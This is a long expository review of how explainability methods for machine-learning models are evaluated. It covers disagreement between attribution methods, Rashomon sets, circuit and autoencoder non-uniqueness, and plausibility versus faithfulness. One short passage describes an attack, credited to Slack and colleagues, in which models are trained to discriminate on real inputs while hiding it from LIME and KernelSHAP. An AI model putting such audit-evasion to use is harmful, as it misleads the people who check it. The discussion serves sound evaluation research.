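Krishna and colleagues also asked the 25 participants in their online study, about half of them from universities, which explanation they would rely on when two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules such as picking a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, a figure based on 12 of these 14 people.

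The disagreements between methods followed a pattern. For both the defendants and the loan applicants, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair did not agree with those in the other.

### Different questions

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) repeated the comparison on the defendants and found similar disagreement. They argue that the methods disagree mainly because they measure different effects, not because some explanations are better than others.

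In a simplified version of their example, a model outputs x₁ + x₂. The average of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is 2, and we want to explain the output for the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | How fast does the output change with this feature? |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 2 | How much does this feature add, compared with a value of zero? |
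| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, with the average as baseline | 1 | 0 | How much does this feature add, compared with its average value? |

The first explanation ranks the features equally, the second puts x₂ first, and the third puts x₁ first. All three are correct, even though they disagree about a very simple model. The table also suggests why Krishna and colleagues found two groups. The gradient and SmoothGrad both answer the first question, while gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both answer the second.

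Koenen and Wright also compared the scores that one feature received across many defendants, rather than the scores of different features for one defendant. In this comparison, the methods that don't rely on plain gradients correlated strongly. This can happen in a linear model because changing the baseline from zero to the average shifts everyone's score for a feature by the same amount. The shift can reorder the features for one person, but it doesn't change which people score highest on a given feature.

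### Is the loan disagreement real?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a four-step protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and what each does with missing features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a version that uses more computation.
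4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on the first three steps.

The third step can make a large difference. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran KernelSHAP ten times on each input from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. With 25 samples per explanation, the default in their software, the average distance between two explanations of the same input was about 83,000. With 50 samples it was 0.45, and with 125 it was 0.21. The distance was probably so large at the default setting because 25 samples are too few to determine 30 scores. A developer who kept the default could find that KernelSHAP disagreed with LIME when repeated runs of KernelSHAP also disagreed with each other.

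The loan explanations pass all three checks. Both explain the same log-odds score using the same four features, both replace missing features with the same baseline applicant's values, and both are exact. So under the protocol, we should report that they substantively disagree.

But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also states the stricter principle that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods also test the same altered inputs. One-at-a-time removal uses only four altered applications, while Shapley values use every combination of the four features. By this principle, the disagreement is due to the choice of method, and we can learn little about the model from it.

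The principle seems too strong. With a shared baseline, these two methods can differ only if features interact. A developer who had never seen the formula could therefore compare the two explanations and infer that short history and high utilization take part in some interaction. Neither explanation would show this on its own.

### Agreement with an established method

Some researchers have used agreement as a test that new explanations must pass. In 2019, for example, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights are not explanations, partly because the weights correlated poorly with two simple attribution methods. Other researchers then presented higher correlations as evidence that their versions of attention were more faithful.

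In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested this practice with five newer attribution methods, two language models and five text datasets. For DistilBERT, a small transformer, attention correlated weakly with all five methods, but the methods also mostly correlated weakly with each other. Two of them, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, are meant to approximate Shapley values, yet their average Kendall correlations with each other ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. On all five datasets, attention agreed with the established method DeepLIFT more than LIME did.

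No new method could do well against references that conflict this much. If two rankings without ties have a Kendall correlation of τ, they put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the same order. A third ranking can match both on those pairs, but on every other pair it has to match one and contradict the other, so its average correlation with the two is at most (1 + τ)/2. For Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP on one set of film-review sentences, τ was 0.04, so even a perfect explanation could average no more than 0.52.

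This argument is weaker for the older model they tested, an LSTM. On the two film-review datasets, the established methods had correlations of 0.44 to 0.97 with one another, while attention's correlations with them were only 0.11 to 0.25, so attention was the exception here. That could mean it is unfaithful or answers a different question, but we can't tell which from the correlations.

Neely and colleagues also argue that explanations can look similar but have uncorrelated rankings. In one film review, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation was 0.01. This is a good objection to correlating complete rankings, which include many unimportant words, but using top-k overlap would partly address it. They further argue that agreement with a reference makes sense as a test only if there is a single ideal explanation, which nobody has shown. The x₁ + x₂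 example supports this, since it has three correct rankings.

They recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit their intuition for the task. That would test plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Agreeing on the same mistake

Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right. Sometimes they agree because they are the same calculation. For example, Koenen and Wright note that gradient × input gives identical results to the simplest form of layer-wise relevance propagation on networks with ReLU activations, a very common type. On these networks, a developer who gets the same heat map from both methods has no more evidence that it is right than one method alone would give.

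Methods can also agree because they miss the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model with one feature x and the output 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, which rises quickly and then levels off. Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the output by 0.993. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, so the gradient and gradient × input both give the feature a score of only 0.034. Integrated gradients gives 0.993 because it takes into account the gradient along the whole path from x = 0 to x = 1. If we want to know how much the feature contributed compared with x = 0, a majority vote among the three methods would give the wrong answer.

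Our two loan methods can also miss the same thing. Suppose a different lender's model adds 4 points each for HU and DQ, and subtracts 4 points each for UD and HQ. An applicant with all four problems scores 0. Both methods give every feature 0, because each feature takes part in one interaction that raises the score and one that lowers it. The explanations agree perfectly, and no feature appears to matter. But if she corrected both her credit history and her utilization, her score would rise by 4, making her more likely to be refused.

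A dishonest lender could even make misleading explanations agree on purpose. LIME and KernelSHAP both test altered inputs, many of which look unlike real ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who trained models to discriminate on real data but not on such inputs. Either method can then give an explanation that hides the discrimination, so comparing them offers little protection.

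### Training models so that explanations agree

Another response to the disagreement problem is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to predict well and also to have explanations that agree. In outline, they minimised

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

where a larger λ gives more weight to agreement. They measured disagreement between the gradient and integrated gradients, using a mixture of Pearson and Spearman correlations.

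On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Methods that the training hadn't included also agreed more. For SmoothGrad and LIME, the share rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy on an electricity dataset fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks still did better than linear models on all three datasets.

The explanations might have agreed because they had become uninformative. To check this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that couldn't help prediction and counted how often one appeared in an explanation's top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened 11.8% of the time with ordinary training and 9.1% with the new training, compared with over 98% for random rankings. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. This is good evidence that the explanations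 still separate useful features from useless ones, but it doesn't show that they rank the useful features correctly.

The training also made the networks more linear, which makes sense because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. Another training technique also made the networks more linear but hardly improved agreement, so linearity wasn't the whole cause.

Replacing 4HU in the loan model with 2H + 2U makes our two methods agree, but it involves a similar trade-off. The lender may prefer the new model because it is easier to explain, but it treats some people differently. Our applicant still scores 9.5, while an applicant whose only problem is a short history now gets 2 points instead of 0. Explanations of the new model also don't explain decisions that the old model made.

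Schwarzschild and colleagues say that better agreement makes the choice of method less consequential, although it doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable. The benefit is real, but the lender can't train for agreement and then cite it as independent evidence that the explanations are correct, because the methods would agree as a result of that training.

### Equally accurate models

So far the comparisons have involved one model at a time. But developers can usually train many models that perform about equally well on the same task. Such a group is called a Rashomon set. In practice, researchers choose a tolerance and include every model they have trained whose performance is within that tolerance of the best.

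For example, if high credit utilization and having several cards at their limit always occur together in a lender's data, one model might use utilization and another the number of cards at their limit. The two models would agree on the score of every applicant in the data, but a faithful explanation would cite a different feature for each model. Someone studying why people default can't tell from either model which of the two features matters.

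Müller and colleagues tested how much models differ when only their random starting weights vary. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger ones on news articles, showing every network the same examples in the same order. They kept the networks within 5% of the best accuracy, which excluded hardly any except on one dataset of radar signals. The remaining networks gave nearly the same outputs, with average distances of 0.002 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their explanations were very diverse in most cases. Müller and colleagues conclude that this diversity makes explanations less useful for learning about the world.

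Explanations of two models can differ even when the models use the same strategy on real data. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.01, but can change its gradient by as much as 10. Explanation methods that use gradients or inputs altered in unrealistic ways may pick up such differences even when the differences have no practical effect on predictions.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) examines whether differences between explanations correspond to differences between models. Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output. They check relations that should hold between outputs. For example, changing a supposedly important feature should move the prediction more than changing an unimportant one.

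They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best. This left 16 models that predict house prices in California and 27 that predict wine quality. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each expected relation failed.

| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
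| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

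The second row shows that, on the wine data, when two models had the same top feature, changing that feature moved their predictions in different directions about one time in seven. Two models can therefore share an explanation but behave differently.

The third row suggests that many differences between explanations don't reflect differences in what the models are sensitive to. But the tests change one feature at a time, and Shapley values, as we have seen, measure something broader. The correct Shapley explanation of our loan applicant would fail the first test. It ranks delinquency top and short history joint bottom, but changing short history moves the score more than changing delinquency does. Spieker and colleagues accept that an explainability method can fail a test without being wrong.

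LIME gave far more uniform explanations than SHAP. On the wine data, the top features differed in 12% of comparisons between models using SHAP, but in less than 0.1% using LIME. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME hides differences between the models. The sets of models also had limited variety, since all 16 house-price models used some form of boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

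### Circuits and features

Researchers who study a network's internal parts examine the mechanism itself, but their explanations aren't unique either. A common goal is to find a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces some behaviour on its own, and then work out what algorithm it implements. If a network computes the same answer along two separate routes, each could qualify as a circuit even if they share no parts.

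Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for incompatible explanations of the same behaviour in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't help, because several algorithms could match the same network. All these explanations passed the usual tests, so finding one that passes doesn't rule out incompatible ones. Large networks may have more or fewer alternatives, but nobody can check every candidate in them.

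Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. They produce a dictionary of features, the recurring patterns in a network's activity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them from different random starting points. Different runs of one autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The overlap also depended on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating such a dictionary as a useful way to break down the activity rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

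A feature that appears in only one run may still be correct, since two dictionaries could each contain part of a longer list. Appearing in every run makes a feature less likely to be an accident of the starting point, but all the runs use the same training method and could share its biases. To find out whether the model uses the feature, a researcher would have to change it inside the network and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

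## What does a comparison with human annotations measure?

Two methods can agree because they share a bias, so many evaluators look for a standard independent of both, often what people consider relevant. Agreement with this standard, called plausibility, was the most commonly tested property in the survey by Nauta and colleagues, where 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative test measured it. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) cite this figure in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* and argue that the practice is a mistake.

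The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Experts or laypeople mark the part of each input that justifies the correct answer, such as words in a review, pixels in an X-ray or facts in an application.
2. The evaluator runs the model and the explainability method on the same inputs.
3. The evaluator cuts each explanation down to its top-ranked features, unless the similarity measure can use the whole ranking.
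4. The evaluator scores the overlap between the explanation and the annotation, and averages over all the inputs.

Suppose an experienced loan officer reads the application with all four problems and marks delinquency and inquiries as the main reasons to refuse it. The notice based on Shapley values matches both, and the one based on one-at-a-time removal matches neither. But both explanations are exact, and the officer has never seen the model's formula. If a colleague had marked short history and high utilization instead, the scores would have been reversed. The scores measure how closely each explanation resembles a particular officer's judgement about borrowers.

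### Marked words

DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER partly for this kind of comparison. Its texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 words to clinical-trial articles of nearly 4,800 words, in which doctors marked the evidence. To score an attribution, the researchers go down its ranking of words and count how many of the words above each cutoff were marked by people. The score is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the marked words come first.

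| Dataset | Attention | LIME | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| Fact-checking | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 |

Attention agreed with people better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, including three of these four, but LIME generally did better on the tests of faithfulness. On the clinical trials, attention picked out much of what the doctors had marked, but deleting the words with the most attention barely changed the model's confidence.

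The scores are also hard to compare across datasets, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of words that people marked, which is large for short questions and tiny for long articles. LIME's seemingly good score of 0.544 on the commonsense questions is below chance.

ERASER also includes a model that selects some of the words and then answers from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues treat its rationales as faithful by construction. Trained without human annotations, the model classified film reviews with an F1 of 0.920, but its rationales scored only 0.012 for agreement with the human ones. This score counts a selected passage as a match only if its overlap with a human-marked passage is more than half of the text the two cover together, so a model that picks scattered words does badly. Counting individual words instead raises the score to 0.322, which is still low for faithful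 explanations of an accurate model.

*Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a rubric for grading written explanations, relies on the evaluator's opinion instead of marked passages. A justification can get a bad grade if the evaluator finds its evidence implausible, although the rubric doesn't assess whether the evidence is true.

### Marked X-rays

A well-known example for images is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021). They trained networks to recognise ten findings in chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and applied seven methods that produce heat maps. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people do at this task.

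Saporta and colleagues measured overlap by intersection over union. They also calculated a hit rate, the share of heat maps whose single most highlighted pixel lies inside the reference outline. The two measures can give different results. One heat map of fluid around a lung had an overlap of 0.078 but counted as a hit.

Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from activity in the network's later layers, generally did best of the seven methods. On average, its overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was nearly 30% lower. The heat maps did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. The model detected tubes, wires and other support devices very well (AUROC 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the heat maps' average overlap with them was only 0.163.

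Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution is part of the cause. Grad-CAM's heat map has 14 × 14 cells, which software stretches over an image of about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels. Each cell is about 143 pixels wide, so the map is too coarse to trace a thin tube even if the model relied on that tube.

### Why a low score is hard to interpret

Treating overlap as a measure of an explanation's quality requires three assumptions.

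| Assumption | How it could fail for a chest X-ray |
|---|---|
| The annotation is right | The radiologist outlined too large an area |
| The model used the same evidence as the annotator | The model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the image |
| The method reported the model's evidence correctly | The heat map highlights the lungs whatever the model relied on |

If the score is low, at least one of these is probably false, but we can't tell which. Saporta and colleagues counted only images where the model had correctly detected the finding, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a model can be right for a different reason from the radiologist's. According to an online catalogue of evaluation criteria from DFKI, a German AI research centre, the central assumption behind these comparisons is that accurate predictions imply the intended reasoning.

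Suppose one hospital treats most of the severe pneumonia cases, and a model learns to recognise the label on that hospital's X-rays. If the test images come from the same hospitals, the model will be accurate. In an X-ray divided into 100 squares, the label covers four squares and the radiologist's outline of the pneumonia covers 12 others. A faithful heat map highlights the four squares with the label, so its intersection over union with the outline is 0. Another method highlights the same 16 squares of lung in every image, regardless of the model. If ten of them fall inside the outline, this unfaithful method scores higher, with an intersection over union of 10/18, or 0.56.

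*Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for heat maps, does not account for this possibility in its description of the task. It evaluates methods on how well they highlight regions that influence the model's predictions, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". If a model relies on the label, no heat map can both highlight the regions that influence its predictions and align with human reasoning.

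### When annotators disagree

People don't always mark the same evidence. In ERASER, the average F1 between individual annotators and the reference ranged from 0.617 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.871 for fact-checking. For film reviews, annotators marked 99% of the words in the reference, but about 31% of the words they marked were not in it. Some of these figures compare annotators with a majority vote that includes their own, so they probably overstate how well two people would agree. DeYoung and colleagues did not collect a second set of marks from doctors for the clinical trials, so there is no figure for those.

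The second group of radiologists overlapped most with the reference when outlining an enlarged heart, and the average overlap there was only 0.720. Saporta and colleagues suggest that boundaries are hard to see without knowing the patient's history, and that radiologists learn different conventions in different places. The radiologists' hit rate was above 0.9 for four findings, so they often agreed on the location but not the exact outline.

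Disagreement limits how well any explanation can score. Suppose two radiologists each outline 100 pixels and have 60 in common, which gives an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. A heat map identical to one outline scores 1 against that radiologist and 0.43 against the other, for an average of 0.71. One that covers everything either radiologist outlined scores 100/140 against both, which is also 0.71. No heat map can do better, because

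average overlap with two annotations ≤ (1 + J) / 2

where J is the overlap between the annotations. For the enlarged hearts, where J averaged 0.720, the limit is 0.86.

If there is only one reference, an explanation can score 1 only by reproducing the choices of whoever drew it. It can also score higher than other radiologists. For two of the ten findings, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference significantly more than the second group of radiologists did. This doesn't mean that it located those findings better than they did.

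Combining annotations can also discard good evidence. If a film review contains three damning sentences and three annotators each mark a different one, a majority vote leaves nothing marked, even though any of the sentences would justify calling the review negative. Evaluators should therefore report how well the annotators agreed and the rule for combining their marks alongside any score.

### The case for plausibility

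Some researchers accept that these comparisons measure plausibility and think plausibility is worth measuring. According to Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which Tim Miller discusses in a 2019 review of research on explanation, people more readily accept explanations that fit their existing beliefs. Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility as a goal because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful.

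Jin and colleagues reply that people can understand an implausible explanation if its form is clear enough. In their example, a model has to tell bees from flies. A vague heat map over the flowers would confuse people, but adding text that describes the highlighted flowers makes it obvious that the model recognised a bee by the flowers, which is a bad reason. An annotator would have marked the bee, so this explanation would score badly even though people understand it.

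*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users never said they wanted to understand how the algorithm works, and concludes that technical fidelity is the wrong goal. This is a good argument against showing users unnecessary detail, but not against faithfulness, because a rejected applicant may not care about log-odds and still want the stated reasons to be the real ones.

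Another defence is that a mismatch with the annotations can reveal a faulty model. A heat map that highlights the hospital's label should worry a developer. But a low score usually indicates a faulty model only if the explainability method is reliable enough. Suppose that the annotations are perfect, 90% of models use the same evidence as the radiologists, and the method reports a model's evidence correctly 70% of the time, whichever evidence the model used. If a failure of either the model or the method produces a low score, 37% of scores will be low. In 73% of the low scores, the model is fine and only the method has failed, while in 19% the model is faulty and the method has reported its evidence correctly. If the method were correct 99% of the time, that 19% would rise to 91%.

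Using the method this way therefore first requires a separate check of its faithfulness. Saporta and colleagues describe a "nightmare scenario" in which people reject a good model because of a bad heat map. They conclude that we should not rely on heat maps to judge whether a model uses the right part of the image.

### The case against rewarding it

Jin and colleagues worry most about misleading explanations, which they define as plausible explanations of wrong predictions. Developers who choose methods for their plausibility will tend to get explanations that look convincing whether or not the model is right. Tests restricted to correct predictions can't detect this, because they exclude every case where a plausible explanation would mislead someone. Jin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students'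 trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct, a person using the AI's explanations can't outperform both the AI alone and the person alone. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a model 90%. If the doctor accepts half of the model's diagnoses, regardless of which are correct, and makes their own diagnosis in the other cases, the combined accuracy is halfway between the two, at 85%. Accepting more of them raises this to at most 90%. But suppose the explanations lead the doctor to accept 95% of the correct diagnoses and only 30% of the wrong ones. If the doctor's own errors are unrelated to the model's, the combined accuracy is then about 95%.

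The theorem assumes that doctors decide whether to accept a diagnosis based only on how plausible the explanation is. In practice, they also look at the X-ray and may reject a wrong diagnosis for other reasons. Still, the example shows why high average plausibility is the wrong goal. Jin and colleagues recommend measuring whether plausibility varies with something useful, such as the correctness of the prediction, so that an implausible explanation indicates a possible error.

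They also argue that plausibility can't measure how transparent an explanation makes a model. An explanation's plausibility score depends on the explanation and the annotation, while its faithfulness depends on the explanation and the model, so they say the two are independent once the explanation is given. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly argues that prior knowledge is independent of the model, so an explanation's agreement with it reveals nothing useful about the model's mechanism.

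Plausibility can be some evidence of faithfulness, even though the annotators haven't seen the model, because they and the model have both learned about the same disease. If most accurate models do rely on the lungs to detect pneumonia, a heat map that highlights the lungs is more likely to be faithful than one that highlights a corner of the image, other things being equal. But we need to know how often models rely on the same evidence as experts, and people use explanations partly to find that out.

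Researchers may also give more weight to how a heat map looks than to a test of the model. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* scored chest X-ray heat maps by how well the model's prediction held up when the model was given only the highlighted parts of the image. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and a related method 0.491, both below a random mask at 0.683. The paper concluded that this test needs caution, because the two methods' heat maps had looked more focused and explainable than others and had done better on another of the tests. That may be right, since scattered pixels preserve a lot of information. But distrusting a test of faithfulness whenever a good-looking heat map scores badly on it would be a poor general rule.

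### Four separate scores

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose keeping such properties apart. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and their framework gives an explainability method four scores:

- Consistency is their term for stability under slight changes to the input.
- Plausibility is how well its explanations match human ones or established medical knowledge.
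- Fidelity is their term for faithfulness.
- Usefulness is how much its explanations help medical professionals do a task, for example by making them faster or more accurate.

A scorecard lists the results, along with the method's intended users, limitations and known failure cases. The framework sets no pass marks, because the right thresholds depend on the application.

Lago and colleagues made this comparison for a model that detects lesions in mammograms. They used 150 synthetic images, half of them with one lesion, so they knew where each lesion was without relying on radiologists' outlines. This removes annotation errors, but knowing where the lesion is still doesn't show what the model used. They compared two kinds of heat map. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to see how much each contributes to the output, and Eigen CAM summarises the main patterns in the network's activity.

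The heat maps changed noticeably when the researchers altered the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. One rotation was by 50 degrees, which is a substantial change. Ablation CAM matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM did. It also had higher fidelity, according to tests that randomised parts of the model or covered the most highlighted region. The model stayed accurate when the researchers covered the region that Eigen CAM highlighted most, which suggests that it didn't need that region. The researchers did not measure usefulness, which would have required medical professionals.

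Some of their evidence on fidelity is questionable. In one example, they covered the most highlighted region and the model's prediction stayed the same, but the heat map changed a lot. They count this as a sign of higher fidelity because the explanation responded to the change in the input. Judged by comprehensiveness, it is a bad sign, because covering the supposedly important region did not change the prediction.

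Separate scores for plausibility and fidelity make a mismatch with human annotations easier to interpret. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that distinguishes sick from healthy patients by patient information in the image background. A heat map that highlights this information has low plausibility but high fidelity, so a developer should fix the model and keep the explanation method. If both scores were low, the developer would first suspect the explanation method.

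However, they recommend testing plausibility before fidelity, and say that an implausible explanation may lack meaningful insight regardless of its connection to the model. They want methods to pass both tests before medical professionals spend time on them. This makes sense for choosing what to show a doctor, who shouldn't be using the flawed classifier anyway. But a developer who followed this order strictly would discard the heat map that exposed the flaw without measuring its fidelity.

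## Can incomplete prior knowledge still test an explanation?

Radiologists and loan officers can only mark what they know about, so their annotations leave out anything nobody has discovered yet. If an explanation names a feature that isn't in the annotations, standard scoring counts it as an error, whether the feature is wrong or only unrecorded.

Suppose the loan officers know from experience that delinquency and high utilization matter, but nobody has studied short credit histories or recent inquiries. The notice based on Shapley values (delinquency and inquiries) and the one based on one-at-a-time removal (short history and high utilization) each match the officers' list on one reason out of two. If a new study then shows that short history matters, the second notice will match on both reasons and rank higher. If the study shows instead that inquiries matter, the first notice will rank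 higher. After both studies, the notices would tie again at 2 out of 2. The model and the notices don't change, so the ranking depends only on which study came first.

A mismatch can also arise because the model and the experts use different evidence. To exclude that cause, the arithmetic below assumes that the model relies on exactly the features that really matter.

### What an incomplete list can tell us

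Two standard measures are useful here:

precision = correct features reported / all features reported

recall = correct features reported / all correct features

Suppose an explanation lists 20 features. Researchers know of 10 that matter, and 6 of those are among the 20. If the other 14 are all wrong, the precision is 6/20, or 0.30. If they are all correct but not yet known to matter, it is 1. We can't narrow this range without more information, but standard scoring reports the lower bound, 0.30, as the precision.

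An assumption about the list can give us an estimate. Suppose that 25 features really matter and the 10 known ones are a random sample of them. The explanation found 6 of the 10, so its estimated recall is 0.6. It has then probably found about 15 of the 25, which makes its precision about 15/20, or 0.75. In general:

estimated precision = recall on known features × number of true features / number of features reported

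But ten features is a small sample. By the usual 95% standard, the result is compatible with anything from 9 to 20 correct features among the 20, so the precision could be between 0.45 and 1. We also need to know that the total is 25, which is difficult in a field where much remains undiscovered. If the total were only 15, the estimate would fall to 0.45.

Comparing two methods is easier. If both report 20 features, the unknown total number of true features scales both precision estimates equally, so it cancels out in the comparison. We could therefore use a large enough random sample of the true features to tell which method was more precise, even without knowing how many features were missing from the list.

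### Well-studied facts come first

Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem when they train a classifier on positive and unlabelled data. Medical records, for example, list the patients with a diagnosis of diabetes, but some of the other patients have it too. The simplest methods assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of all positive cases, an assumption called "selected completely at random". It fails if doctors are more likely to diagnose severe cases. A classifier that is good at detecting severe diabetes and bad at detecting mild diabetes will then look better than it is.

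Prior knowledge about features probably has the same bias. Researchers tend to find strong effects before weak ones, and to study features that are easy to measure or already known to be important. Explainability methods may also find strong effects more easily. In that case, recall will be higher on the known features than on the rest.

The bias can even put two methods in the wrong order. Suppose again that 25 features matter, researchers know of 10, and each method reports 20.

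| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Known features found, out of 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Undiscovered features found, out of 15 | 2 | 12 |
| Precision by standard scoring | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Precision estimated by assuming a random sample | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Actual precision | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Method B is twice as precise, but Method A wins on both the standard score and the estimate.

If we knew how likely each true feature was to be on the list, we could correct for this by giving more weight to the unlikely ones. But we rarely know these probabilities, and no weighting can help with features nobody has had the means to discover.

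### Science questions with one reference explanation

*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) measured how much an incomplete reference can distort scores. The explanations in the study cover why the answer to a school science question is correct, not why a model gave it, so the results don't measure faithfulness.

They used a collection of 4,400 exam questions, each with one reference explanation that combines about six facts. One question asks what will probably happen when people clear trees from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation goes through several small steps: a tree is a plant, plants have roots, roots inhibit erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. One model's explanation included the facts that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that clearing a forest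 means cutting down trees. The explanation is strong but shares no facts with the reference, so automatic scoring rated it neither relevant nor complete.

Two language models picked a shortlist of about 29 facts per question, because rating all 9,000 available facts for every question would have taken about 40 million judgements. Experienced science teachers then rated each shortlisted fact from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (core). They found that the reference explanations were missing about 18 relevant facts per question, or 80,600 in total. They also rated 1.5% of the facts in the reference explanations as irrelevant.

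Jansen and colleagues then compared automatic scoring with human judgement on 50 questions, using three models whose explanations averaged about eight facts. Automatic scoring counted an explanation as complete if it contained every reference fact that the teachers had rated 2 or higher. For the human judgement, one of the researchers decided whether the facts formed a complete chain of reasoning. A teacher agreed with 89% of these decisions.

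| Model | Relevant facts, automatic | Relevant facts, manual | Complete explanations, automatic | Complete explanations, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator (T5) | 53% | 82% | 10% | 44% |
| Fact ranker (TFR-BERT) | 72% | 93% | 36% | 72% |
| Hand-built templates | 74% | 79% | 21% | 44% |

For every model, the manual check found at least twice as many complete explanations as automatic scoring did. Automatic scoring also put the templates well ahead of the text generator, while the two were about equal in the manual check.

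The automatic relevance scores already used the teachers' ratings but counted any fact outside the shortlist as irrelevant. The explanations contained 327 such facts, and the table implies that about two-thirds of them were relevant. So even after a large effort to fill the gaps, automatic scoring still treated many correct facts as errors.

In a separate test, which model did better depended on which facts counted as relevant. Models ranked facts from most to least relevant, and Jansen and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is high when relevant facts come near the top. Against the original references, RoBERTa scored 0.57 and TFR-BERT scored 0.49. RoBERTa also led, by 0.68 to 0.58, when every fact rated 1 or higher counted as relevant. But when only facts rated 2 or higher counted, TFR-BERT led by 0.63 to 0.61. TFR-BERT may have had an advantage here because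 it was trained on the teachers' ratings.

### More than one correct explanation

A reference can lack whole alternative explanations as well as individual facts. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised this problem for graph neural networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes several of the pitfalls they identified. A network that has to distinguish graphs containing pattern A from graphs containing pattern B can learn to detect only B and answer "A" by default. The reference explanation for half the graphs is pattern A, but a faithful explanation won't highlight A because the network never uses it. Conversely, a trivial method such as highlighting the nearest nodes may match the reference.

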